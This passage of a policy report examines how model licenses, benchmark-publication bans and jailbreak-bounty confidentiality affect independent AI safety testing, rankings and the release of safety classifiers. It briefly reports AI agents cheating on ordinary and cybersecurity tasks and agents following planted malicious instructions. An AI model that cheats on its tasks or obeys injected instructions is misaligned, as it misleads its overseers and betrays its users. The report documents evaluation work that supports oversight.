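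People without an institution behind them are the most likely to miss out. Southen, an artist, might have had trouble qualifying as an expert evaluator. Longpre and colleagues also cite outside research that found model weaknesses in languages with relatively little training data. A developer can't easily recruit testers for every such language in advance, especially if it doesn't yet know which ones are a problem.

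Researchers can also be excluded because of where they live. Anthropic's bounty policy excludes anyone living in a country under US sanctions, whatever they want to test, though the company may have little legal choice. Longpre and colleagues suggested a US research program, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, as a starting point for approving testers. It would need foreign partners to reach researchers elsewhere, so they proposed including international universities and nonprofits.

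A developer should not give a version of its model without safeguards to everyone who applies, and a government institute can protect such a model better than most individuals can. That concern is a much weaker reason to deny protection to people testing the version already on sale. They need no special access, only some assurance that they can report what they find without losing their accounts.

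## Does license variety make models harder to compare?

License variety slows comparisons and sometimes keeps a model out of them, but it has not prevented large public rankings. Evaluators have to comply with each model's terms separately, so every unfamiliar license adds work. A single clause against publishing test results can damage a ranking more than several unfamiliar licenses that allow publication.

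### One test on four models

Suppose a university team wants to rank four models by how often they write malicious software when asked. It sends each model the same 300 requests, counts the useful answers and publishes the percentages. The models are Llama 4; Gemma 4, which Google released under Apache 2.0; a model under Mistral's research license; and Claude, which Anthropic hosts.

Gemma 4 needs almost no legal work because the university's lawyers have probably approved its license, Apache 2.0, many times for ordinary software. Llama 4 takes longer because Meta's use policy bans generating malicious code, with no exception for tests, so the team must accept some risk or ask Meta for permission. Mistral's research license doesn't restrict what the team can ask the model to generate, but the team has to check that its funding doesn't connect the project to any commercial activity.

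Claude comes with the most documents. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* incorporate a usage policy, a policy on supported countries and regions, and further terms for specific services. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance, so the team might have to provide this information partway through the test. Without Anthropic's agreement, the team could lose its account before finishing the test.

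The answers change if a private auditor runs the same test for a paying client:

| Model | Terms to satisfy | University team with a public grant | Auditor paid by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama 4 | Meta's license and use policy | Doubtful, because of the ban on malicious code | Equally doubtful |
| Model under Mistral's research license | The license alone | Allowed | Needs a separate license |
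| Claude | Anthropic's commercial terms and three other documents | Risky without Anthropic's agreement | Risky without Anthropic's agreement |

Permission from Meta doesn't cover Anthropic's model. If each new set of terms takes the team a day to sort out, these four models take four days. Adding nine more models under Apache 2.0 would add hardly any legal work, while adding nine under different custom licenses would bring the total to thirteen days. The work grows with the number of distinct licenses, not the number of models. This is only a rough rule, since the second Llama license is quicker to read than the first, and a request to Meta could take weeks. The four sets of terms don't have to be compatible with one another, though they might if the team wanted to combine the models.

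An auditor who can't get a separate license from Mistral has to leave its model out and rank only the other three. If the missing model was the one most likely to write malware, readers would not see the result they most needed. Toscano found that developers usually put their largest open model under a restrictive license, so an evaluator who tested only permissively licensed models would tend to miss the strongest ones. Strict clauses cause these gaps, so they would remain even if only four licenses existed.

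A team that ran all its tests on a single platform would save some programming but would still have to read every developer's terms. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers models from many developers, but AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out separate terms for each seller, including Anthropic.

### Bans on publishing benchmarks

Some providers let people use a model but forbid them to publish how well it performs. Luma AI makes image and video generators, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services" or conduct any security or vulnerability test. Customers also may not use the service through any "software, tool, agent, device, or mechanism", which would rule out automated testing and, read literally, using a web browser. Luma can immediately suspend accounts that break these rules.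 It can also agree to exceptions in a customer's order, but ordinary subscribers have little bargaining power.

Testing through Luma's API doesn't seem to avoid the publication ban. Luma AI's *API Terms of Use* (2026) supplement the company's other terms, so an individual who uses the API has to follow both, although the ban on automated tools presumably doesn't apply to API use.

The *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026) of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, contain almost the same ban but limit it to results published "publicly". A customer could apparently run a benchmark to help its own staff choose a product, but could not add the score to a public ranking. The *Video AI Terms of Service* of Pond5, a stock video marketplace, allow disclosure with the company's prior written permission. That is more flexible, but it could make a ranking misleading, because Pond5 could approve good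 results and refuse bad ones.

Fireworks AI, which hosts other developers' open-weight models, restricts testing itself. *Acceptable Use Restrictions*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in force in July 2026 that forbids using Fireworks "for benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". ConductAtlas's AI-generated summary describes this as a ban on benchmarks run for competitive purposes, but the clause does not limit the ban to those purposes.

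An evaluator could argue that a safety test measures the model, not Fireworks' service. Downloading the weights and running the model elsewhere would usually be simpler, but nobody can do that with a model that only its developer hosts.

It is unclear how well these bans would hold up in court. According to ConductAtlas, enforceability varies by jurisdiction, and neither US nor EU competition law has uniformly resolved the question. It is also hard to tell how common the bans are. ConductAtlas found the "type of provision" in Fireworks' clause on 250 of 343 platforms, but that figure does not measure benchmark bans because the category includes much broader restrictions, such as a company's right to limit its services by region.

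Safety rankings don't usually cover models from Luma, Cognition, Pond5 or Fireworks. The bans may therefore matter more to people comparing video generators or coding agents than to people comparing chatbots.

Confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect on tests of the best-known models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the reward programs that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign agreements covering everything they find. Anthropic's agreement requires them to get the company's consent before disclosing a jailbreak elsewhere, even after the company has fixed it. If the same jailbreak works on both companies' models, the finder may not be free to tell the second company about it, and could not publish a comparison.

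Each of the two companies also grades jailbreaks by its own unpublished criteria. A flaw that one company grades as severe might get a low grade from the other, so the grades would be a poor basis for a ranking even if the finders could publish them.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and publishes its own ranking. They do credit Anthropic with a more open program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

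Even a temporary delay can complicate a comparison. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is reasonable from one company, but an evaluator who has found problems in five companies' models may have to wait for the slowest of them, by which time some of the others could have released new versions.

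### Can someone else repeat the test?

A hosted model can change while keeping the same name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of whether models could tell if a number was prime. Between March and June 2023, updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed their scores by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the test on them.

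Michaelov and colleagues suggest that providers let users choose an exact model version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that they will honor that commitment. They know of no provider that does all of this.

Some providers' terms let them change their services freely. Luma AI, for example, may change or discontinue any part of its service at any time, although it promises reasonable efforts to give 30 days' notice before it drops an important feature. Changes apply only to orders placed or renewed afterwards. Two teams could therefore run the same test in the same week on different versions because one subscribed earlier.

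Fireworks can close an account with or without cause, according to ConductAtlas' *Fireworks AI Terms of Service*. An evaluator who lost their account would have to find another host for the same model, and small differences in how the two companies run it could affect the results.

A change in license terms can also stop people from publishing a repeat of a comparison, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a team publishes a ranking in January, and in March one provider bans the publication of benchmarks. The January results may still be online, but a new customer who checked them in April could not publish the findings.

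Most changes to terms are less dramatic, but someone still has to read them. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* lists three new versions of Fireworks' terms in July 2026. One introduced mandatory arbitration, which generally requires users to settle disputes outside court, and another mainly renamed a product.

Governments can also interrupt access. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak. FAR.AI still included the model in a ranking it published on July 29, 2026, but a team halfway through a test when access stopped would have had incomplete results, even under a better license.

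Open-weight models are much easier to retest because a team can keep the exact version it used. Michaelov and colleagues recommend storing a copy that the team can pass on "if the license allows". Apache 2.0 allows sharing the copy, but NVIDIA's research license does not. If NVIDIA removed a model from its website, a second team might have no lawful way to get it. The second team would also need to know which software and hardware the first one used, since both can affect the results.

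### Rankings that exist anyway

Despite these obstacles, evaluators regularly publish comparisons of models from different companies. The safety testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It includes results of jailbreak attacks on 54 models, although most major providers forbid jailbreaking.

Another of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, including four with open weights (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The cheating rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With differences that large, a ranking can be useful even if a few models are missing.

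Gray Swan does not state in its overview of the tracker which terms or permissions it relied on. Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Some of those developers may have given it permissions that a doctoral student would not get. Gray Swan's earlier red-teaming contest with the UK's AI Security Institute ranked models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Some AI labs co-sponsored the contest and received all the attack data, according to Gray Swan's summary of the results.

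In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four companies' models under identical conditions and found very large differences. It argues that a fair comparison needs a shared measure, because developers had described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor. FAR.AI does not mention licenses as an obstacle, but it also tests models for many developers before release, so it probably has less trouble getting permission than most evaluators.

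Government institutes have also published comparisons. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and found that all of them cheated. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has compared several Chinese models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that open-weight model about eight months behind the leading models in April 2026.

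The center's comparisons also cover safety. In an earlier NIST evaluation, agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model then available were, on average, 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. NIST also compared Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking with American models and lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Some Kimi models have a modified MIT license, so nonstandard terms have not kept the whole family out of comparisons.

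These evaluations are weaker evidence of what a small research group could do. CAISI can download open-weight models like anyone else, but it also has agreements with American developers. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the government did not disclose the details of those agreements. A university would have to compare the same models under the public terms or negotiate its own agreements.

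Published rankings are also a biased sample, because they come from evaluators who finished their comparisons. A group that dropped a model on its lawyer's advice might not mention it, and a group that gave up would have nothing to publish. The rankings are good evidence that license variety doesn't make comparison impossible, but they can't show how many comparisons it has prevented.

### Time, money and test methods

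People who test models often complain about problems that a standard license would not fix. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some say they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Larger benchmarks need so much computing power that they are becoming too expensive to run. Researchers also often have to share one connection to a model with other testers, and its usage limits can stop them from finishing a large test.

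Testers may also get different versions of a model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave some outside testers a version of GPT-5 without safety training or filters, and that the longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* adds that several organizations could read the models' written reasoning. If another developer offers only its public product, an evaluator can't fairly compare the two models' scores, because OpenAI's would show what its model can do without safeguards, while the other would partly show how well that developer's safeguards work.

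Even two public products can be hard to compare, because outsiders can't reliably separate a hosted model's behavior from the effects of the hidden instructions, filters and other tools around it. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that researchers can compare such models "only in principle" unless providers address this problem and that of unannounced changes. With open weights, a team can run each model without those additions.

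Different test methods can produce very different results even when the license stays the same. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed it closer to the older GPT-5. DeepSeek has a product to promote, and The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Anyone can download V4, so their disagreement is about how to measure it.

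Testing a model less can also make its ranking less certain. NIST based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, all of which involved exploiting software flaws. The other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas, so the estimate for Kimi K3 had a wider margin of error.

None of these evaluators tried to separate the effect of license variety from the effects of cost, access and test methods. But their work suggests that even a team with an unlimited legal budget would struggle to rank models fairly if it had three days and a shared connection to each model.

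## Can researchers combine models and share the resulting safety work?

Researchers can usually combine models and datasets in private and publish a paper about the result, but they can't always release the combined model. A team that tests four models side by side can follow each license separately. If the team merges two of those models, or trains one on another's answers, the new model may have to satisfy several sets of terms at once, and sometimes no license is compatible with all of them.

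People who never merge models can face this problem too, because a fine-tuned model depends on its training data as well as on the original model. The data may have its own license, or may come from a hosted model whose terms include an output clause. *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning accounts for 50% of the links between models on Hugging Face, while merging accounts for only 4%.

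### The logic of license compatibility

*A License-Based Search Engine* (Moreau, Serrano-Alvarado and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to work out which licenses are compatible. The method was designed for datasets and source code, but the same reasoning applies to models. It starts with a list of 72 actions, such as modifying a work or using it commercially. Each license gives every action one of four statuses, from least to most restrictive: undefined, permitted, required and prohibited. License B is at least as restrictive as license A if B's status is at least as restrictive as A's for every action.

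If someone can take a work under license A and put it under license B without violating A, then B is compliant with A, and A is compatible with B. This often works in only one direction. CC BY, a Creative Commons license, allows almost any use as long as the user gives credit, while CC BY-NC also forbids commercial use. A team can therefore add CC BY material to a collection under CC BY-NC, but it can't add CC BY-NC material to a collection under CC BY, because it would be granting commercial rights it doesn't have.

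However, a share-alike term requires derivative works to keep the same license, so a stricter license violates it just as a looser one does. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) makes the same point about copyleft software licenses such as the GPL, which have a similar rule. A no-derivatives term prohibits sharing a changed version under any license.

Under this logic, a conflict exists when no valid license complies with all the source licenses. Suppose a team adapts two datasets into one, the first under CC BY-SA and the second under CC BY-NC. Taking the strictest status for each action gives a license that requires credit and share-alike and prohibits commercial use. CC BY-NC-SA has these terms, but using it would breach the first dataset's license, which requires adaptations to be shared under CC BY-SA. Using CC BY-SA would breach the second dataset's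 license, because CC BY-SA allows commercial use. The team can work with both datasets in private but has no license under which it can publish the combination.

*Ensuring License Compliance in Linked Data with Query Relaxation* (Moreau and Serrano-Alvarado, 2021) deals with such conflicts in database searches by dropping the datasets that cause them. This can leave a search with no results, so the method also loosens the search terms. A safety team can drop a dataset too, but its model may be worse as a result.

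The prototype's logic is too simple for some model licenses. It ranks prohibitions above duties, so it would count a license that banned giving credit as stricter than one that required it. It would then treat the license requiring credit as compatible with the one banning it, although nobody could obey both. The prototype has separate checks only for share-alike and no-derivatives terms, and Moreau and colleagues acknowledge that other constraints are possible.

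Many terms also depend on circumstances. Kieffer and Serrano-Alvarado (2025) give the example of stock image licenses that limit reuse to a particular country, period or purpose. Mistral's revenue limit and Meta's exclusion of Europeans from its multimodal Llama 4 models are similar terms, and neither can be reduced to a single status such as "permitted".

The number of licenses matters mainly because someone has to interpret them all. Moreau and colleagues' program needs about n²/2 comparisons to sort n licenses, or roughly 13,000 for the 162 license types on Hugging Face, which a computer can do almost instantly. But someone would first have to translate the 162 legal texts into statuses, and a mistake in one could affect every combination that includes it.

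### Mismatch, proliferation and conflict

Mismatch is one of three problems that Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) see in model licensing. It means publishing a model under a license written for software or creative works. Their paper, *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (revised January 2026), counted 9,730 models under CC BY-NC 4.0 on Hugging Face in May 2025, more than under the Llama 2 license. Creative Commons licenses have no rules about what a model generates, so a developer who chose CC BY-NC 4.0 to prevent commercial use may not be able to stop people from selling the model's outputs.

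Duan and colleagues use "proliferation" for the way copyleft terms spread to derivative works, though the word usually refers to the growing number of licenses. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists license conflicts that can arise along a model's family tree, including two that involve copyleft. Someone may release a derivative without the copyleft terms, or combine works under two copyleft licenses that each have to cover the whole result. A conflict can also arise when a model's license has AI-specific restrictions but its derivative is under an ordinary license.

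MixLoRA is an example of conflicting licenses. Its makers released it under Apache 2.0, but they fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which has Meta's custom license, using a dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0. Apache 2.0 allows commercial use, which the dataset's license forbids, and contains none of Meta's use restrictions. Someone who reads only MixLoRA's own license would miss both problems.

The law may be more permissive than this analysis suggests. Duan and colleagues list three opposing views: that weights may not qualify for copyright, that nobody has to follow a license they never accepted, and that distillation doesn't create a derivative work because outputs aren't part of the original model. All three are plausible, but none would help a team that has accepted a contract with an express rule about outputs.

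Copyleft may be especially hard to apply to models. After Duan and colleagues submitted their own licenses to the Open Source Initiative for approval, the lawyer Pamela Chestek questioned whether copyleft could work when people use one model to train another, through distillation or synthetic data. In *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, Chestek (2025) compared this to a known problem with databases and warned that it could "easily become unmanageable". Someone replying in the same thread agreed that it would be challenging and could expose downstream users to liability.

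### A program that checks for conflicts

Duan and colleagues built a program called MG Analyzer to find these problems before a release. The user writes a short script that lists each dataset, model or piece of software in a project, its license, and what the developer did with it. These actions can include combining, training, generating outputs, distilling and publishing.

The program uses this script to work out what each product contains. For instance, a merged model contains material from both originals, while a model trained on another model's outputs may contain none of that model's weights. The program then applies each license's definitions to decide whether the product is a derivative and which terms it must carry. If several copyleft licenses apply, the program looks for one license that is compatible with all of them. If there isn't one, it picks one of the copyleft licenses and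 reports an error.

The program also checks whether the developer had the necessary rights. Fine-tuning a model requires the right to modify it, and if the model is itself a combination, the program checks for that right in every component. The user must say whether they plan to keep the result in-house, share it or sell it, because many terms apply only to some of these uses.

The results come as notices, warnings and errors. A notice covers a routine duty, such as keeping a copy of the license. A warning might concern a use restriction or a license that the developer can revoke. An error indicates a more serious problem, such as commercial use of a non-commercial work.

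In one test, Duan and colleagues combined a Vietnamese language model under the AGPL, a copyleft license that also covers some online services, with a Chinese-language model under the GPL. The program put the combined model under the AGPL and warned that anyone selling access to it should disclose its source code. It gave no such warning about selling text the model generated. When they combined two models under non-commercial Creative Commons licenses, the program reported errors for selling access but not for selling the generated text.

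The program is deliberately cautious. One setting treats model weights as source code, which brings them under software licenses, and the program reports fewer issues if the user turns this setting off. Duan and colleagues also offer their own ModelGo licenses as a solution, so they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of existing licenses. The reported issues are best treated as questions for a lawyer.

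They also checked the history of SmolLM-360M-Instruct, a small model under Apache 2.0 whose developers fine-tuned it partly on conversations generated by Llama 3.1. For the whole chain, including a later derivative, the program produced six notices and six warnings. One of the warnings was that Meta's use restrictions apply to the conversations. Neither the dataset's page nor the model's page mentioned those restrictions.

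The program also seems to have missed a naming rule. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* requires the name of any distributed model trained on Llama's outputs to start with "Llama". SmolLM's name doesn't, but none of the program's 22 report types covers names. Duan and colleagues note that people disagree about whether training on Llama's outputs makes SmolLM a derivative. The naming rule doesn't depend on the answer, although it may not bind someone who downloaded the conversations without accepting Meta's license.

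The program can only be as good as the user's description of the project, and the information on Hugging Face is often incomplete. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) adds that one model can depend on another without containing any part of it, so the connection is easy to overlook. Safety researchers know what they did themselves but may not know where a dataset's author got the answers in it.

### What developers allow people to do with outputs

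Clauses about a model's outputs can determine whether researchers may use its answers to train a safety tool. Five major developers set considerably different terms, and Meta has changed its terms between versions of Llama.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) bans using outputs to improve other large language models, except Llama 2 derivatives. Llama 3's license had a similar ban. It also had a naming rule for models made with the Llama materials, but that rule didn't mention outputs. Llama 3.1's license extended the naming rule to models trained on outputs, and the *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same wording. Llama 4's license keeps the rule but doesn't ban training other models.

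These changes explain why descriptions of "the Llama license" disagree. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, an AI-generated summary, says users can't use Llama's outputs to improve a "competing" language model. It describes Llama 3, so it is out of date for Llama 4 users. It also understates the old ban, which covered other language models whether or not they competed with Meta's.

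Under Google's terms for the Gemma models before Gemma 4, a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly to Gemma counts as a derivative, so Google's use restrictions apply to it. A narrow classifier might fall outside this definition, although one trained to copy Gemma's judgments does perform similarly to Gemma on its one task. Gemma 4's Apache license has no clause covering model outputs.

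OpenAI bans using its outputs to develop competing models. The May 1, 2025 version of the OpenAI Services Agreement exempts models that mainly classify or organize data, but only if they are "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". OpenAI's *Business terms* contain the same exception. Another exception covers customizing models through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which doesn't give the customer any weights to release.

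Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is more permissive about classifiers but harder to interpret. It allows customers to train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as sentiment analysis and content categorization tools. But it also says that customers may not train AI models without written permission, and it prohibits using outputs as "training targets", the answers a model learns to reproduce. Someone who trains a categorization tool on Claude's labels is using those labels as training targets.

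The list of prohibited uses is probably meant to cover competing models, so the listed classifiers are probably allowed. A team planning to release its work should still ask Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

xAI's terms, last updated on May 5, 2026, ban using its service or outputs to develop competing models or services. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development* quotes the clause, which also bans "distilling model data" and contains no exception for research or classifiers. The ban on distillation has no express limit to competitors, so it could cover a small classifier that learns to copy Grok's labels.

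| Terms | Training on outputs | Conditions on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Banned for other large language models | Llama derivatives are exempt from the ban |
| Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 4 | Allowed | Name must start with "Llama" if distributed |
| Gemma before Gemma 4 | Allowed | Use restrictions apply if it is meant to perform like Gemma |
| Gemma 4 | Allowed | None based on outputs |
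| OpenAI, May 2025 | Banned for competing models, with an exception for classifiers | Classifiers relying on the exception may not be distributed |
| Anthropic | Banned for competing models, with some classifiers allowed | None stated for permitted classifiers |
| xAI, May 2026 | Banned for competing models, along with distillation | None stated |

None of these clauses exempts academics. A ban on competing models may affect them less than the old Llama ban did, because most safety research doesn't produce a rival chatbot. But a free university model can still compete with a commercial one, and OpenAI's agreement doesn't define competition.

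A restriction on a model's outputs does not automatically apply to every model later trained on them. OpenAI's agreement binds its customers and makes them responsible for people using their accounts, but it has no term binding a stranger who downloads a model that a customer trained. Anthropic also forbids helping someone else train a competing model, so a team that published a large collection of Claude's answers might have to explain that it wasn't trying to do this. How well any of these clauses could be enforced is a separate question.

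### A harmful-content classifier, from training to release

Suppose a university team in Toronto wants to build a classifier that detects posts encouraging self-harm. It takes 20,000 posts from a dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0 and asks an OpenAI model to label each one as harmful or harmless. It then fine-tunes Llama 4 to give the same labels.

The team can do all this in private. Meta allows people to modify Llama 4 and train it on other models' outputs, and its policy is not meant to prevent uses like detecting encouragement of self-harm. The dataset's license allows non-commercial research. OpenAI's exception covers models that mainly classify data, so the team doesn't need to decide whether its classifier competes with OpenAI's products.

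The team can probably also publish a paper that describes the method, reports how often the classifier makes mistakes and quotes some posts with credit to the dataset. It owns the labels under OpenAI's agreement and could publish them too, but if it included the posts, it would have to follow the dataset's non-commercial terms.

The "No Publicity" clause in OpenAI's agreement bars each side from using the other's name on its websites or media, or making public statements about their relationship, without written permission. Read literally, this might cover a methods section that names the OpenAI model. The clause looks like a rule about marketing, and OpenAI has a separate policy on sharing and publication. But the agreement takes priority if the two conflict, so it would help if OpenAI stated that scientific papers are exempt.

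Releasing the weights is much harder. The Llama 4 license would allow it if the team included a copy of the license and the required notice, and followed the naming and "Built with Llama" rules. These conditions are inconvenient, but the team could meet them in an afternoon.

The non-commercial dataset is harder to deal with, because it is unclear whether a classifier counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it does, the team should credit the dataset and forbid commercial use of the classifier. Meta's license allows commercial use but doesn't require the team to allow it too, so the team can comply with both licenses. However, a social media company, which might have the most use for the classifier, could not then use it in its business.

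OpenAI's clause is the biggest obstacle. Its exception for classifiers no longer applies once the team distributes the weights, even for free. The release would then be allowed only if the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI's products and services, and it might, because OpenAI offers its own tool for detecting harmful content. The team could argue that a free research model for one type of content isn't a competitor, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that interpretation.

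| | Llama 4 license | OpenAI's agreement | CC BY-NC 4.0 dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train and test in private | Allowed | Allowed for a classifier | Allowed for non-commercial research |
| Publish a paper | Allowed | Probably allowed, despite the publicity clause | Allowed, with credit |
| Release the weights | Allowed, with naming and notice duties | Doubtful, and barred if the classifier competes | May require credit and a ban on commercial use |

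The team might be able to offer a free website where people can test the classifier. OpenAI's exception excludes models that are distributed or commercially available, and a model offered only through a free website is arguably neither. Other researchers could use the website to measure the classifier's accuracy, but they couldn't inspect its weights or adapt it to another language. The team would also have to pay to keep the website running.

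The answer depends on which model labels the posts. If Claude had labeled them, Anthropic's guidance on categorization tools would give the team a better argument for releasing the weights. With Grok's labels, it would be unclear whether the training counts as distillation. If Llama 4 labeled the posts itself, the only output clause to follow would be Meta's naming rule, which the team already has to follow. The team could also use OpenAI's own gpt-oss models, because their Apache license doesn't restrict what people train on their outputs.

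A share-alike dataset could make the release impossible. If the posts were under CC BY-NC-SA and the classifier counted as an adaptation, the team would have to release it under the same or a compatible license without adding restrictions, but Meta's license would still require users to follow its use policy. MG Analyzer has a specific error for extra terms that may violate a Creative Commons license in this way. The team would need a different dataset or base model, since replacing the OpenAI labels wouldn't resolve the conflict.

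In the original example, the team can reasonably read all three sets of terms, and most of the difficulty comes from one strict condition in OpenAI's. Switching from Llama 4 to a model under Apache 2.0 would remove the naming rule but not that condition. OpenAI could solve most of the problem by allowing people to distribute non-commercial safety classifiers. The team would still need to settle the dataset question, which has no agreed answer.

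*Modelling the Compatibility of Licenses* explains that when a work can be released, terms that are too restrictive make it hard to reuse, while terms that are too loose may not protect it. Safety researchers often want others to reuse their classifiers, so they have good reason to check the licenses of the models and data they use before training, since replacing 20,000 labels afterwards means training the classifier again.

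### Why developers restrict outputs

Anthropic gives both safety and commercial reasons for its restrictions. A model trained on Claude's outputs may learn Claude's abilities without its safety measures, and Anthropic can't see how people use the new model or stop them from misusing it. Anthropic also doesn't want customers to use its service to build direct competitors.

The safety argument is reasonable for a general chatbot. Someone could use Claude's answers to train a small model to answer difficult chemistry questions, then release it without safeguards. A classifier that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" poses much less risk, which may be why Anthropic allows such tools.

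But whether a model competes with Claude is a poor test of whether it is dangerous. A university's safe general chatbot could break the rule, while a specialized model with a dangerous use might not. Other parts of Anthropic's terms may forbid that use, but the output clause seems better designed to protect Anthropic's business than to prevent harm. The condition in OpenAI's exception is even harder to justify on safety grounds, since a harmful-content classifier is usually more useful for safety if its developers can share it.

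Meta's current rule mainly ensures that Llama gets credit. Developers can train models on Llama's outputs and release them, but the models' names must begin with "Llama", and any goodwill from using the name belongs to Meta. Safety researchers can accept this much more easily than a ban. The rule could become awkward if a team used outputs from several models and another developer also wanted its name to come first.

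### Have licenses stopped safety releases?

There is little direct evidence that license terms have made it harder for researchers to combine models or share the resulting safety work. *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues that restrictions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms can limit independent evaluation, red-teaming and efforts to reproduce results, but it doesn't identify a safety project that changed or withheld a release because of those restrictions.

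In the cases Duan and colleagues describe, however, the makers of MixLoRA and SmolLM released their models under Apache 2.0 despite possible problems with the upstream terms. This suggests that some developers either overlook these terms or don't consider them a serious risk. But neither is a safety project, and a university's legal department may be more careful than most people who upload models.

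A decision not to release something is also easy to miss. If the Toronto team published its paper and code without the weights, readers might assume it was worried about misuse or hadn't had time to prepare them. The team could also avoid the problem from the start by using a weaker model to label the posts. It would then release the classifier on schedule, with no sign that a license had made it less accurate.

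## Do licenses hold users and developers to account?

Licenses give developers little power to hold users to account, and give users almost no power over developers. One argument for custom licenses is that they let a developer find and act against people who break a term, such as a ban on surveillance. This only works if the ban applies to the person using the model and somebody notices the breach. Even then, the developer needs a court, or at least a hosting site, to take its side.

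### How often do license terms get lost?

License drift is the loss or change of license terms as people reuse datasets and models. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected the license labels of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then looked for the models in GitHub projects.

The tracing covers far fewer models than the headline figure. Jewitt and colleagues searched GitHub only for the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. They looked for each model's full name in Python files, then checked that the code loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models in about 136,000 projects. The paper gives the same number of projects before and after the check, so one of the two project counts is probably wrong. A program called ScanCode identified the licenses in each project.

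The team then compared licenses across 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5% of the links, the two licenses conflicted under the team's rules, almost always because the application had a permissive license and the model had stricter terms. Most of these conflicts involved AI-specific licenses, such as the RAILs. Only 0.4% of the applications using a model with an AI-specific license kept a license of that kind.

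*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), a newer study by the same group, put that last figure at 4.2%, about ten times higher. The increase probably comes from how the study selected its sample rather than from developers becoming more careful. It followed complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application, so it left out every model whose page lists no training data. Only about 7% of the models on Hugging Face list any. It also calculated the 4.2% only from chains in which all three items had a recognizable license.

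The counting also differs. Each combination of dataset, model and application is a separate chain, so an application that uses a model with twenty listed datasets can count twenty times. A few such applications could substantially change a percentage this small. The newer study also has only about 24,000 applications. They may be better maintained, because the group's closely related work excluded GitHub projects without a single star, the site's equivalent of a like. In both studies, more than 95% of the links still lose the AI-specific license. StarCoder, a model that writes code, is typical, as 314 of the 321 applications with a known license had dropped its terms.

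The 2025 figures also allow a rough test of whether application developers pay attention to a model's license. If they ignored it, they would keep each type of license about as often as that type appears among all applications.

| Type of license on the model | Applications that kept this type | This type's share of all license labels in applications |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
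| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AI-specific | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Permissive terms survive 91.9% of the time, which is close to what would happen if everybody ignored the model's license and picked their usual one. Copyleft terms survive clearly more often than they would if everybody did that. Some of the effect may come from people who prefer copyleft for everything, but programmers have also had decades of practice with these licenses and have tools that check for them. Copyleft is strict, so strictness alone can't explain why AI-specific terms disappear. Unfamiliarity probably plays a part, which would make some of this loss a result of having so many different licenses.

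### Does a changed label prove a breach?

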